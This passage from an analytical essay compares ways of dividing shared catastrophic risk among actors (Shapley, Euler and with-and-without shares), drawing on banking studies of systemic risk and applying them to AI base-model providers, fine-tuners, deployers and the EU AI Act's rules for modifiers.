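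The Shapley values approach the Euler shares as both companies are split into smaller pieces. If A divides into two halves, each with half the losses, A's combined Shapley value rises from 60 to 63.3. If both companies divide into ever smaller pieces that arrive in random order, the growing group soon contains about equal fractions of A and B, and the combined Shapley values approach 75 for A and 20 for B. These are the Euler shares, which stay the same however the companies divide. The methods differ here because Shapley adds each company whole, while Euler adds both a little at a time.

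Tasche showed that a with-and-without share never exceeds the matching Euler share. This holds for any risk measure that is sub-additive (pooling never creates extra risk), homogeneous of degree one and continuously differentiable (its slopes change without jumps).

This is because a measure with these properties curves upward as one actor grows and the rest stay fixed. The with-and-without share is the average slope during that growth, and the Euler share is the slope at the end, where it is steepest. Suppose A grows from nothing beside a full-sized B. Until A reaches 60 percent of its full size, the fund rises at a rate of 25, because the year in which B loses 60 still counts among the worst two. After that it rises at 75. A's with-and-without share is the average, 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 75 = 45, and its Euler share is the final rate of 75. B's growth never changes which years are worst, so its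 rate is 20 throughout and both its shares are 20. The kink at 60 percent breaks the smoothness condition, but the result still holds because the slope never falls.

Without sub-additivity, the result can fail. For example, a provider and a deployer might create 12 points of risk together and none apart, with the risk proportional to the square root of the product of their sizes. Doubling both sizes then doubles the risk, so the Euler shares add up to the total, at 6 points each. The with-and-without shares are 12 points each.

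The allocation also depends on where the growth starts, which is the charge-theory version of the dispute over baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining machine-learning predictions, writes the Aumann-Shapley allocation with an explicit reference point for the start of growth, which was zero in the examples so far. If a regulator instead began counting when developer A was already at full size and B and C had not yet started, A would keep its original 30 points, and the later increase of 19.6 would divide into 13.3 for B and 6.3 for C. A's share would then be 4.3 points higher than its Shapley value.

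The table gives the results in percentage points, except that trading and lending are in millions and the 100-year example is in units of loss. Where ordinary Euler shares don't add up to the total, the last column gives Aumann-Shapley shares instead.

| Case (total risk) | Stand-alone | With-and-without | Shapley | Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (49.6) | 30; 20; 10 | 21.6; 12.6; 5.6 | 25.7; 16.2; 7.7 | 25.8; 16.2; 7.6 (size as hazard) |
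| Interchangeable (10) | 10; 10 | 0; 0 | 5; 5 | no single slope |
| Supply chain (12) | 1; 0; 0 | 12; 10; 7 | 5.5; 4; 2.5 | 5.5; 4; 2.5 (size as participation) |
| Provider and nine fine-tuners (12) | 0; 0 each | 12; 0 each | 10.8; 0.13 each | 10.8; 0.13 each (size as participation) |
| Trading and lending (5) | 3; 4 | 1; 2 | 2; 3 | 1.8; 3.2 |
| 100 years (95) | 75; 50 | 45; 20 | 60; 35 | 75; 20 |

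### The stand-alone ceiling

Several sets of shares add up to the total risk, so choosing between them requires another test. Finance most often uses the stand-alone ceiling, under which no actor or group may bear more than the risk it would create by itself. The allocations that add up to the total and meet this ceiling form the core.

In the independent case, A can bear at most 30 points, B 20 and C 10. The limits for pairs are 44 for A and B, 37 for A and C, and 28 for B and C. The Shapley values stay within all these limits, with pair totals of 41.9, 33.4 and 23.9, and so do the rescaled with-and-without shares and the division by hazard. Equal division fails because it assigns 16.5 points to C. The limits therefore exclude equal division here but don't determine which of the other three methods is best.

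A limit on what the other actors bear together also sets a minimum for the actor left out. If B and C together may bear at most 28 of the 49.6 points, A must bear at least 21.6, which is its with-and-without share. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, prefer this reading for banks, since a division can't realistically leave and operate alone. It suits AI developers for the opposite reason: they are already separate companies, so a threat to leave the pool is meaningless. It still seems fair that each should bear at least the risk it adds to everyone else's.

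In the interchangeable case, the floors are zero and any split of the 10 points is in the core, including one that puts all of them on X. The ceiling therefore doesn't help choose a split in the case where the methods disagree most.

In the supply chain, no allocation can limit every actor to the risk it would create alone, because the stand-alone risks are 1, 0 and 0 and the total is 12. The floors cannot all be met either, because they sum to 29, more than the total. The deployer and the fine-tuner would each create no risk alone, but together they account for 11 of the 12 points.

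The ceiling makes sense where pooling reduces risk and the parties are sharing a saving. Where combination creates danger, a floor makes more sense, with every group bearing at least the risk it would create alone. The provider and fine-tuner should then bear at least 5 points together, and the provider and deployer at least 2. The Shapley values of 5.5, 4 and 2.5 satisfy this easily. But the floor gives an odd result with the nine fine-tuners. The provider and any one of them would create the whole 12 points, so that pair must bear all 12 and the other eight fine-tuners nothing. Since this holds for every such pair, no fine-tuner bears anything and the provider bears everything. An industry that mixes complementarity with redundancy, as the AI industry probably does, may have no division that comfortably meets either the ceiling or the floor.

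### Denault's route from the ceiling to Euler allocation

For banks, a stricter ceiling determines the choice of method. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, argued for the properties that a fair allocation should have, then looked for rules that have them. His main result justifies Euler allocation, which allocates by the slope of the risk measure. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) explain the central property, stability, as meaning that no division or set of divisions gains by withdrawing fully or in part.

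The condition forces every charge to equal its Euler share because it also applies to groups that include a division only "in part". Let k be the charge to some division and s its Euler share, and suppose the bank sets aside a hundredth of that division. The rest of the bank bears the total minus k/100, but by itself it would have a risk of about the total minus s/100. If the rest may not bear more than its own risk, k must be at least s, and the approximation becomes exact as the slice shrinks. So no division's charge can be below its Euler share, and since the charges and the Euler shares add up to the same total, none can be above it either.

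So at most one allocation can pass. The Euler shares pass if the measure is sub-additive as well as smooth and homogeneous of degree one, because the measure is then convex and no smaller portfolio is charged more than its own risk.

If only whole companies can withdraw, A's share in the 100-year example can be anything from 45 to 75, so the Shapley values of 60 for A and 35 for B are in the core. If companies can also withdraw in part, the Shapley values are no longer in the core, because nine tenths of A and all of B would together bear 54 + 35 = 89, more than their own expected shortfall of 87.5. Under the Euler shares, they would bear exactly 87.5.

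Denault's argument is strong for exposures that can be divided cleanly, but I would not rely much on it for AI models. A trading desk can transfer a tenth of its positions to someone else. An AI developer could perhaps transfer a tenth of its customers, but it could not transfer a tenth of a dangerous capability.

Euler allocation can also treat equal actors unequally. *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations and the gradient allocation principle* (Buch and Dorfleitner, 2008) links properties of the risk measure to properties of the Euler shares. The shares add up to the total if and only if the measure is homogeneous, and they stay within the stand-alone ceiling if and only if it is sub-additive. As Csóka and Pintér report the result, the shares treat equal actors equally only if the measure is linear, which means that pooling never reduces measured risk.

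A change to the 100-year example shows how this happens. A still loses 100, 0 and 50 in the three bad years, but B now loses 0, 90 and 60. Each company alone needs a fund of 75, and together they need 105, so each adds 30 to the other. The companies are identical in any comparison of group risks, so equal treatment requires 52.5 each. The Euler shares are 75 for A and 30 for B, because they depend only on the system's two worst years, with total losses of 110 and 100, and B lost nothing in the year with a total of 100. A defender of Euler allocation can reply that the companies are not really equal, because A's losses fall in worse years. But the year left out, with a total loss of 90, is only slightly less bad than the year with a total of 100.

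### The impossibility theorem

Csóka and Pintér prove that no rule can combine the stand-alone ceiling, equal treatment and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an actor's share must not rise if its stand-alone risk and the risk it adds to every group all fall or stay the same. The theorem covers coherent risk measures, which include expected shortfall but not value-at-risk. A risk measure is coherent if the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of its parts' risks, scaling a portfolio scales its risk in proportion, a portfolio that does worse in every scenario never has lower risk, and adding cash reduces risk by exactly the amount added.

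A simplified version of Csóka and Pintér's example shows the conflict with three trading desks. Risk is measured as the largest possible loss. Two rise desks each lose 1 million if interest rates go up, and a fall desk loses 1 million if they go down. Each desk alone has a risk of 1 million. The fall desk combined with either rise desk also has a risk of 1 million. The two rise desks together have a risk of 2 million, as do all three desks together.

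The ceiling allows only one allocation here. The fall desk and one rise desk may together bear at most 1 million, so the other rise desk must bear at least 1 million. The same is true with the rise desks swapped, so each rise desk bears 1 million of the 2 million total and the fall desk bears nothing.

Suppose a second bank has three desks that each lose 1 million in a different event, so any group of them has a risk of 1 million. The desks are alike, so equal treatment gives each a third of a million. Like the fall desk, each has a stand-alone risk of 1 million and adds nothing to the risk of any group of other desks in its bank. Monotonicity therefore requires the fall desk to bear the same share, a third of a million, but the ceiling requires its share in the first bank to be zero.

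The ceiling and monotonicity conflict even without equal treatment. If some rule met both conditions while favouring certain desks by name, one could apply it under every relabelling of the desks and average the results. The average would still meet both conditions and would also treat equals equally, which is impossible.

Csóka and Pintér add an example in which a division can lower its charge by misreporting its results. Five divisions face 19 equally likely scenarios, and the core contains a single allocation. If one division does worse by 3 in one scenario, or merely reports that it does, the core again contains a single allocation, in which that division's charge is 1 lower. Any rule that meets the ceiling must therefore give the division this lower charge.

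The theorem still allows cases without conflict. Where every actor adds less to larger groups, as in the independent case, Shapley shares always meet the ceiling, because in any order of entry the members of a group add no more than they would by themselves. Conflicts arise when an actor adds less to some larger groups but more to others. A rise desk, for example, adds nothing to the fall desk but adds 1 million to the fall desk and the other rise desk together. Csóka and Pintér cite simulations in which the Shapley value exceeded the ceiling in about 40 to 60 percent of randomly generated cases with three or four divisions, and they expect the frequency to grow with more divisions.

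So no rule can meet every requirement. The Shapley value can exceed the ceiling. Euler allocation stays within it but is not monotonic. In the original 100-year example, suppose B takes precautions that cut its loss in the third bad year from 40 to 5. B's stand-alone risk falls from 50 to 32.5, the risk it adds to A falls from 20 to 5, and the total risk falls from 95 to 80. B's Euler share nevertheless rises from 20 to 30, because the worst two years are now those with total losses of 100 and 60. Its Shapley value falls from 35 to 18.75.

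For AI developers, the ceiling seems like the better requirement to drop. Supply chains can't meet it anyway, and a scheme that charges a company more for making its products safer would discourage the safety improvements it is meant to encourage.

### Choosing by the decision

The with-and-without figure for everybody who would act together is the right one for deciding whether to act. These figures don't add up to the total, but that matters only when somebody uses them to raise money. If a regulator tried to collect a fund of 95 from A and B by their with-and-without shares, it would raise only 65.

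When a fund charges actors for a fixed budget, their shares have to add up to that budget, which leaves the Shapley and Euler methods. Shapley suits actors that are either in or out, like a base model that a company releases or doesn't. Euler suits quantities that people can change gradually, because its charge per unit equals the cost of adding another unit. If the fund charged A 60 per unit and B 35, A would pay a fifth less than the cost of each unit it added, while B would pay 35 for a unit that costs 20.

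Holden considers assigning a newcomer only the increase it causes and dividing the rest among the others as if the newcomer were absent. He accepts that this may sometimes be fair, but the newcomer would need a reason for special treatment. Every AI company is a newcomer in this sense when it releases a model.

Deciding where to adjust requires the slopes at the present position. Tasche divides each actor's Euler share by its stand-alone risk to find where risk is concentrated. The ratio is 100 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 76 percent for the system. Slightly expanding an actor whose ratio is below the system's lowers the system's ratio, so a bank would look to B for room to grow.

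Because Euler shares are slopes, they also become inaccurate as the portfolio changes. Shrinking A by 10 percent cuts the fund by 7.5, exactly as its Euler share predicts, but shrinking it by 60 percent cuts the fund by 35 rather than the predicted 45. Holden raises a similar point about commitments that last several years, because the rest of the portfolio will change before they end. He proposes simulating the later portfolios and averaging the Euler share over the whole period. In his two-year example, a new investment earns 4.4 percent on its allocated capital in the first year and an expected 5.1 percent over both years.

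## How one system-wide risk was divided among banks

After the 2008 crisis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, were the first to use the Shapley value to divide a banking system's risk among its banks. In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) treat the banking system as a portfolio of banks that can fail.

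In their model, a bank fails when the value of its assets drops below a fixed level. That value depends partly on a factor common to all banks and partly on the bank's own luck. When a bank fails, its creditors lose 55 percent of what it owes them. The total risk is the system's expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 0.2 percent of cases. The group risk of any set of banks is the expected shortfall of those banks alone, and each bank's share is its Shapley value. Tarashev and colleagues chose failure probabilities and correlations in line with estimates by Moody's KMV, a credit-risk firm, for 65 large international banks at the end of 2007. The average bank had a 0.11 percent chance of failing within a year.

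### Why large banks bear more than their size suggests

In one example system, three big banks hold 40 percent of the business and five small banks hold the rest. Each big bank is 11 percent larger than a small one, but its share of the risk is 25 percent larger. If 25 small banks hold the remaining 60 percent instead, each big bank is about 5.6 times the size of a small one, and its share of the risk is about 18 times as large.

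To see why, suppose two banks each fail in 2 years out of 100, never in the same year, and a failure costs 20 for the large bank and 10 for the small one. The average loss in the worst two years is 20 for the large bank alone and 10 for the small bank alone. It is also 20 for both together, because the worst two years are the ones in which the large bank fails. The Shapley values are 15 and 5, so the large bank, at twice the size, has three times the share.

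Tarashev and colleagues prove that this holds for any two banks that differ only in size, as long as neither adds more risk to a larger group of banks than to a smaller one. In the proof, if a set of failures that includes the small bank is bad enough to count among the worst cases, it still counts when the large bank replaces the small one, but the reverse may not be true. The large bank therefore appears in at least as many of the worst cases and does more damage each time. They conclude that regulators' charges should rise faster than bank size. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016), the journal version, keeps the result. The condition about larger groups excludes complementarity, so the proof doesn't cover an AI supply chain.

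### Contribution and participation

Tarashev and colleagues call a bank's Shapley share its contribution to systemic risk. They contrast it with participation, the loss the bank is expected to cause in the system's worst cases. Participation is the bank's Euler share of expected shortfall. In the two-bank example, the large bank's contribution is 15 and the small bank's is 5. Their participation is 20 and 0, because the small bank doesn't fail in either of the two worst years.

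They recommend using contribution to set rules that limit risk, and participation to price insurance against a system-wide crisis. An insurer that covered the two worst years would never pay out for the small bank, so the bank's fair premium would be zero.

Participation, like other Euler shares, can also change abruptly. In another example, five small banks each hold 7 percent of the system, five large ones each hold 13 percent, and risk is measured by value-at-risk at the 99.9 percent level. When the banks' fortunes are loosely linked, value-at-risk is 14.3 percent of the system, the loss from two large banks failing, so participation assigns all of the risk to the large banks. When the link is somewhat tighter, value-at-risk is 15.4 percent, the loss from four small banks failing, so participation assigns all of it to the small banks. With the same change, the large banks' contribution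 rises from 66 to 72 percent.

Participation and contribution can also rank banks differently under expected shortfall. Tarashev and colleagues give an example with four banks of equal size. Bank C has a 0.62 percent chance of failing, mostly for reasons of its own. Bank D has a 0.28 percent chance, but it tends to fail when the others do. C has the higher participation, at 26 percent to D's 25, but D has the higher contribution, at 27 percent to C's 20, because it makes joint failures worse.

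### Three rules for the same target

A bank that holds more capital is less likely to fail. Tarashev and colleagues compare three ways of setting banks' capital so that the system's expected shortfall meets a fixed target. The table shows how much capital each rule requires, as a percentage of the banks' combined assets.

| Rule | Banks differ only in exposure to the common factor | Banks also differ in size |
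|---|---|---|
| Every bank has the same chance of failing | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Every bank has the same Shapley share for its size | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| The banks hold as little capital as possible in total | 3.78 | 4.3 |

In the first system, equalising the shares saves capital because it demands more from the banks that tend to fail together. In the second, four large banks have little exposure to the common factor and sixteen small ones have a lot. The cheapest way to meet the target is to demand more capital from the small banks. Equalising the shares instead demands more from the large ones, which costs even more than ignoring the banks' effects on each other.

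These systems are invented, but the reason applies generally. The cheapest rule depends on how much the total risk falls when a particular bank adds a little capital, and a Shapley share doesn't measure that. A regulator may still prefer equal shares because they seem fairer, though in the second system they cost 0.3 percent of all assets.

### Loans between banks

The 2010 model leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause another. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) add these loans in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*. The paper counts only the losses of creditors outside the banking system. A bank's loss on a loan to another bank eventually reaches its own owners or outside creditors, so counting that loss too would count the same money twice.

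Suppose one bank lends to another, the borrower fails, and the loss makes the lender fail too. The lender's outside creditors lose money, so the participation method assigns that loss to the lender. The contribution method divides the extra risk equally between the two banks, because the loan would not exist without both of them.

Drehmann and Tarashev test this on nine banks that owe outsiders equal amounts. Without any loans between the banks, the expected shortfall is 4.01 percent of the system's size, and each bank's share is 0.45. If four banks lend to a fifth, the hub, the total rises by 0.94 points. The hub's contribution rises by about half of that, to 0.90. The four lenders split the other half, about 0.12 each, which raises their contributions to 0.56. Participation is 0.64 for the hub and 0.66 for each lender, so by that measure the hub looks slightly less important than the banks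 to which it passes losses.

The difference is clearest if the hub only passes money between other banks and owes nothing to outsiders. Its participation is then zero, because its failure causes outsiders no direct losses. But its contribution is 0.22, because it connects banks that would otherwise be separate.

A bank's contribution is measured correctly only if removing the bank also removes the harm it does to others. When a group excludes a bank, Drehmann and Tarashev replace the remaining banks' loans to it with a safe asset, and their borrowing from it with borrowing from outsiders. An earlier study of Canadian banks used a shortcut that kept each bank's losses as they were in the full system. In a network where the hub borrows from four banks and lends to four others, the shortcut gives the hub a share of 1.56, compared with 2.06 under the full calculation.

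### Twenty real banks

Drehmann and Tarashev then apply both measures to 20 large, internationally active banks. They take balance sheets for the end of 2009 from the Bankscope database, and failure probabilities and correlations from Moody's KMV. Banks publish their total lending to other banks, but not which banks they lend to, so Drehmann and Tarashev build two networks that fit the totals. One spreads the loans as evenly as possible. The other, the most extreme of 225 random variations, concentrates them among fewer pairs of banks. They draw a million sets of shocks, trace the chains of failures, and average the losses in the worst 1 percent of cases.

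Without loans between the banks, the total risk is 3.2 percent of the system's size. It is 4.3 percent with the even network and 4.4 percent with the concentrated one. The table shows the shares of five of the banks, also in percent of the system's size.

| Bank | Contribution, even network | Contribution, concentrated network | Participation, concentrated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
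| F | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| K | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| M | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Bank E is an important source of risk for the banks that lend to it, so its contribution is a third higher than its participation. Bank R is vulnerable to its borrowers, and its participation is about 50 percent higher than its contribution. Across all 20 banks in the concentrated network, switching from contribution to participation moves about 8 percent of the total risk from some banks to others. Switching networks while keeping contribution as the measure moves roughly half as much. The guess about the network matters far more for bank K, whose contribution rises by two thirds when the network is switched.

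Size explains little in this group. Without loans between banks, the ranking by contribution is almost the same as the ranking by chance of failure, and the largest bank comes fourteenth. This is consistent with the theorem about size, which compares banks that are otherwise identical, but it shows that size can be a poor stand-in for risk.

### Why CoVaR doesn't add up

The best-known alternative to these measures uses market prices. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier define an institution's CoVaR as the value-at-risk of the whole financial system when that institution is in a given condition. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's value-at-risk when the institution is in distress minus the system's value-at-risk when the institution's losses are at their median.

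Suppose 100 identical institutions always gain and lose together, with a median loss of zero. Whenever one suffers its 1-in-100 loss, the system does too, so each has a ΔCoVaR equal to the entire system's value-at-risk, and the 100 figures add up to 100 times that amount. This is useful as a warning, because small institutions that move together can be as dangerous as one giant bank, as Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out. But the figures need not add up to the total, because each describes the state of the whole system when one member is in trouble.

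Adrian and Brunnermeier also multiply ΔCoVaR by an institution's size to compare institutions in dollars. That corrects the hundredfold count in this example, but the dollar figures still don't always sum to the system's value-at-risk. For two equal banks with independent, normally distributed losses, they sum to about 71 percent of it.

Adrian and Brunnermeier caution that ΔCoVaR measures association, not causation. A bank whose shares fall whenever the market falls has a high ΔCoVaR whether or not it did anything to cause the fall. The advantage of ΔCoVaR is that anyone can estimate it from share prices, as Adrian and Brunnermeier do for listed American financial firms from 1971 to 2013.

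### The order in which banks fail

Among banks, as in a supply chain, some of the orders that the Shapley value averages over are impossible. If two banks own the same assets, a shock to those assets can't make the one with more capital fail while the other survives. In the Bank of England paper *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison (2012) average over only the orders of failure that a shock could produce.

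In the model, each bank owns domestic and foreign assets, and a shock hits some mixture of the two. Banks that own more of the affected assets relative to their capital fail earlier. A crisis begins when the failed banks' assets exceed a threshold, such as half of all the assets in the system, and the bank whose failure crosses the threshold is pivotal. A bank's share of the system-wide risk is the fraction of possible mixtures for which it is pivotal.

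In an example with three banks, any two hold more than half of the assets, so the second bank to fail is always pivotal. The banks' shares of the system-wide risk are 38, 42 and 20 percent, but each would be a third if every order of failure were equally likely. Bank 2 has the largest share even though it is the smallest and has the most capital relative to its assets. It splits its assets evenly between the two kinds, so it tends to fail second, after a bank that specialises in the kind the shock hits harder.

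The shares can change sharply with the set of banks or the threshold. Adding a fourth bank with very little capital changes them to 79, 21, 0 and 0 percent. The fourth bank is the weakest, but it has no share because it fails too early to be pivotal. If its failure also causes the other three to fail through unpaid loans, its share rises to 100 percent. In the original example, lowering the threshold to a fifth of all assets makes the first failure pivotal, and Bank 2's share drops from 42 percent to zero.

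These figures show which bank would tip the system into crisis after a severe shock, but they don't account for how likely each bank is to fail. They would be a poor basis for charges, because a bank can increase its share by becoming safer. Garratt and colleagues suggest using them instead in reverse stress tests, where supervisors start from a crisis and look for the failures that could lead to it. They leave the application to real banks for later work.

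Weighting the orders by their likelihood could still help with an AI supply chain, where only two of the six orders are possible. If the fine-tuner joined before the deployer in three cases out of four, the provider would get 1 of the 12 points of risk in the supply-chain case, and the fine-tuner and deployer would get 5.5 each.

### From banks to AI developers

The difference between contribution and participation matters for AI because harm often appears far from its source. A base-model provider that sells only to other companies resembles the hub that owes nothing to outsiders. Its share would be zero if an analyst counted only the harm to each company's own customers.

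When Tarashev and colleagues raise the exposure of 10 out of 20 banks to the common factor from 0.3 to 0.7, the total risk rises from 4.0 to 6.8 percent of the system's size, and those 10 banks' share of it rises from 44 to 60 percent. The total rises because their measure averages the worst losses, which are larger when banks fail together. This result doesn't carry over to the probability of at least one catastrophe, which falls when failures are more closely linked. If developers A, B and C from the independent case shared a flaw so completely that B and C caused catastrophes only when A did, that probability would fall from 49.6 percent to 30 percent, although three catastrophes could then happen at once.

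The larger obstacle is data. Tarashev and colleagues' method requires each bank's size, its chance of failing, the loss if it fails, and how often banks fail together. Banks publish balance sheets, credit-risk firms estimate their failure probabilities from market prices, and supervisors can demand unpublished data, including who lent to whom. For AI developers, there is no agreed measure of size and no record of catastrophes, and no supervisor has comparable figures for all of them. The capital rules also rely on a formula for how much extra capital lowers a bank's chance of failure, and nobody has an equivalent for safeguards on an AI model.

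The Shapley value is additive, which would help where the evidence is this thin. A regulator that doubts any single risk model can take a weighted average of the group risks from several models, and each actor's share is then the same weighted average of its shares under the separate models. Tarashev and colleagues recommend this for banks, where experts disagree about whether crises start with bad loans or with lenders withdrawing their money. The averaged shares still add up to the averaged total risk, but their accuracy depends on the models and the weights.

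## Base-model provider, fine-tuner and deployer

In the supply-chain case, the Shapley value weights all six possible orders of arrival equally and assigns 5.5 of the 12 points to the provider, 4 to the fine-tuner and 2.5 to the deployer. The actual order was provider, fine-tuner, deployer. Assigning each company the risk it added when it arrived gives 1, 4 and 7 points respectively.

### The real order

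The main attraction of the real order is that its figures are risk levels that actually occurred. The risk was 5 percent the day before the deployer launched its product and 12 percent the day after. The deployer could also examine the fine-tuned model before launching, so it could see the danger better than the provider could when training the base model. And because the deployer came last, its 7 points equal its with-and-without share, which correctly predicts how much the risk would fall if the product were withdrawn.

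But this split assigns the deployer risk that the earlier companies made possible. If the deployer had built the same product on the unmodified base model, it would have added only 1 point. The other 6 points require all three companies, but the split follows the order in which they acted and assigns all 6 to the last one. The provider's share stays at 1 point whether its customers build harmless or dangerous products, so the split gives it no reason to care who they are.

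The order can also depend on chance business timing. If the deployer had launched its product on the bare base model and hired the fine-tuner a year later, the deployer's share would be 1 percentage point and the fine-tuner's 10, although the finished product and its 12 percent risk would be the same.

Even the rule that the base model comes first holds only for its first version. Many providers sell access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers, so a provider can put a stronger model underneath products already on sale. If such an upgrade raised the risk from 12 to 20 percent, dividing the risk by the actual order of contributions would assign all 8 new points to the provider, although the fine-tuner's data and the deployer's product helped create them. The provider would be assigned 1 point for its first model and 8 for the upgrade, mainly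 because of when it released each one.

### Who benefits from a precaution

The choice between the two splits matters most when a company could make the system safer. If the provider develops safeguards that are hard to train away, the risk from the provider and fine-tuner falls from 5 to 2 percent, and the total falls from 12 to 6 percent. The figures are the same if the provider does nothing and the fine-tuner leaves the existing safeguards in place. If the deployer instead installs a filter that blocks all the danger its product adds, the total falls to 5 percent. The table shows how each precaution changes the share of the company that takes it.

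| Precaution | Total risk | Share in the real order | Shapley share | With-and-without share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider hardens its safeguards | 12 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 5.5 → 3 | 12 → 6 |
| Fine-tuner leaves safeguards in place | 12 → 6 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 1.5 | 10 → 4 |
| Deployer installs a filter | 12 → 5 | 7 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 7 → 0 |

If a regulator charged companies for each point of risk in their share, dividing the risk in the real order would reward the deployer in full, because its share falls by the same 7 points as the total, but the provider would get nothing for hardening its safeguards. Under the Shapley value, every company would get a partial reward. The provider's share falls by 2.5 points when it removes 6 points of risk, and the deployer's falls by 2.5 when it removes 7. Only the with-and-without shares reward all three companies in full, but they add up to far more than the total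 risk.

So the real order suits a regulator who worries mainly about careless deployers, but it is a poor choice for one who thinks misuse is best stopped inside the base model.

The group risks also don't reflect what a precaution would cost, as the earlier example of a cheap filter showed, or why a company acted as it did. One fine-tuner might train the model on laboratory manuals for a hospital and make it more dangerous as a side effect, while another deliberately removes the model's refusals and sells the result. If each raises the risk from 1 to 5 percent, and to 12 percent with the deployer, every method gives them the same share. The shares differ only if an "absent" company is defined as one taking reasonable care, as in the remedy described earlier for unequal control. The hospital's fine-tuner may then owe nothing, while the other still owes a share.

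### Weights that anyone can download

When a provider publishes its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), nobody can list the later actors, so nobody can fill in a row for each. The provider's Shapley share depends less on who those actors are than on whether their contributions duplicate one another.

If any one modifier is enough to create the whole 12 percent risk, as with the nine interchangeable fine-tuners, the provider's share approaches 12 points as the number of modifiers grows. With ninety-nine modifiers it is 11.9 points. If 100 modifiers instead each cause 0.12 units of average harm in separate ways, for a total of 12 units, the provider's share is 6 units. In that case the provider's share is half of the total for any number of modifiers. Most real cases probably fall between these two. As long as each further modifier adds no more risk than the one before,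 the provider bears at least half of the risk that depends on modification.

Open weights also make it unclear what the provider's absence means. When a provider closes, a model it sold only through an API becomes unavailable, but copies of published weights remain. If absence means closing after publishing the weights, the base model's 1 point becomes part of the baseline, and the fine-tuner and deployer create the other 11 points by themselves. Their Shapley shares are then 7 and 4, and the provider's is zero.

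This zero is the right answer for a regulator deciding whether to shut the provider down, because a shutdown would achieve nothing. It is a perverse measure of the provider's contribution, because the provider would have escaped its share by making the release irreversible. To measure contribution, the provider's absence has to mean that it never published the model.

### A provider that saw it coming

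The group risks are also the same whether the provider knew exactly what its customers would do or had no idea. An analyst who wants foresight to count could instead divide a forecast of the risk, assigning each company the amount by which its decision raises that forecast.

Suppose that when the provider releases its model, there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will fine-tune it in the dangerous way. If somebody does, there is an 80 percent chance that a deployer will launch the product. If nobody fine-tunes the model, nobody deploys it.

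- After the release, the forecast is 0.5 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5) + 0.5 × 1 = 5.8 percent.
- After the fine-tuning, it is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 percent.
- After the launch, it is 12 percent.

The provider's share is therefore 5.8 points, the fine-tuner's 4.8 and the deployer's 1.4, which add up to 12. If the later steps had seemed almost impossible at each stage, the shares would have been close to 1, 4 and 7, as in the real order. If the later steps had seemed certain, the provider would have received all 12 points.

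That last result is hard to accept, because the more predictable a fine-tuner's misconduct, the less it would owe. A company that everybody expected to strip out the safeguards would owe nothing. The provider could also lower its share by claiming that it had expected no trouble, so somebody else would have to make the forecast. Foresight seems to justify giving the provider extra duties, but not excusing the companies that came later.

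### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require any of this arithmetic, because it assigns duties by role. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

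The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

The substitutes can be much stricter than the test they replace. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations before it counts as a provider, while one that doesn't know it can use only a tenth as much.

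A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present. It justifies the rule partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably anticipate how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones.

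Dividing duties by what the provider can foresee is sensible, but computing power is a poor guide to what it can foresee. Anyone who publishes a capable model can predict that someone will try to remove its safeguards, and removing them takes far less than a third of the original computing power. In the supply-chain case, the fine-tuner that removes them adds 4 points to the risk when it joins, and the risk would fall by 10 points if it left. It would still use too little computing power to count as a provider under the indicative test.

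The Commission's underlying criterion might cover this fine-tuner, because removing safeguards may well change a model's systemic risk significantly, and the guidelines call for case-by-case judgement. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies with the one-third threshold. It presents the high threshold as sparing most developers a regulatory burden. A small company that strips out safeguards could reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider.

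The threshold can also miss the combined effect of successive modifications. Two companies could modify the same model one after the other, each using a fifth of the original computing power, and neither would become a provider. The Commission chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

Other rules in the guidelines move duties without changing any group risk. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out the use of its model there, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider. The developer can therefore transfer the provider's duties to a deployer by adding a sentence to its licence.

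Publishing a model under a free and open-source licence can also remove duties, including the duty to give documentation to companies that build on it. The Commission reasons that public weights and public information about the model's design and use already make it transparent. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which covers the most dangerous cases. For other open models, the law removes the duty to inform later actors, and the providers of these models are the least likely to know who those actors are.

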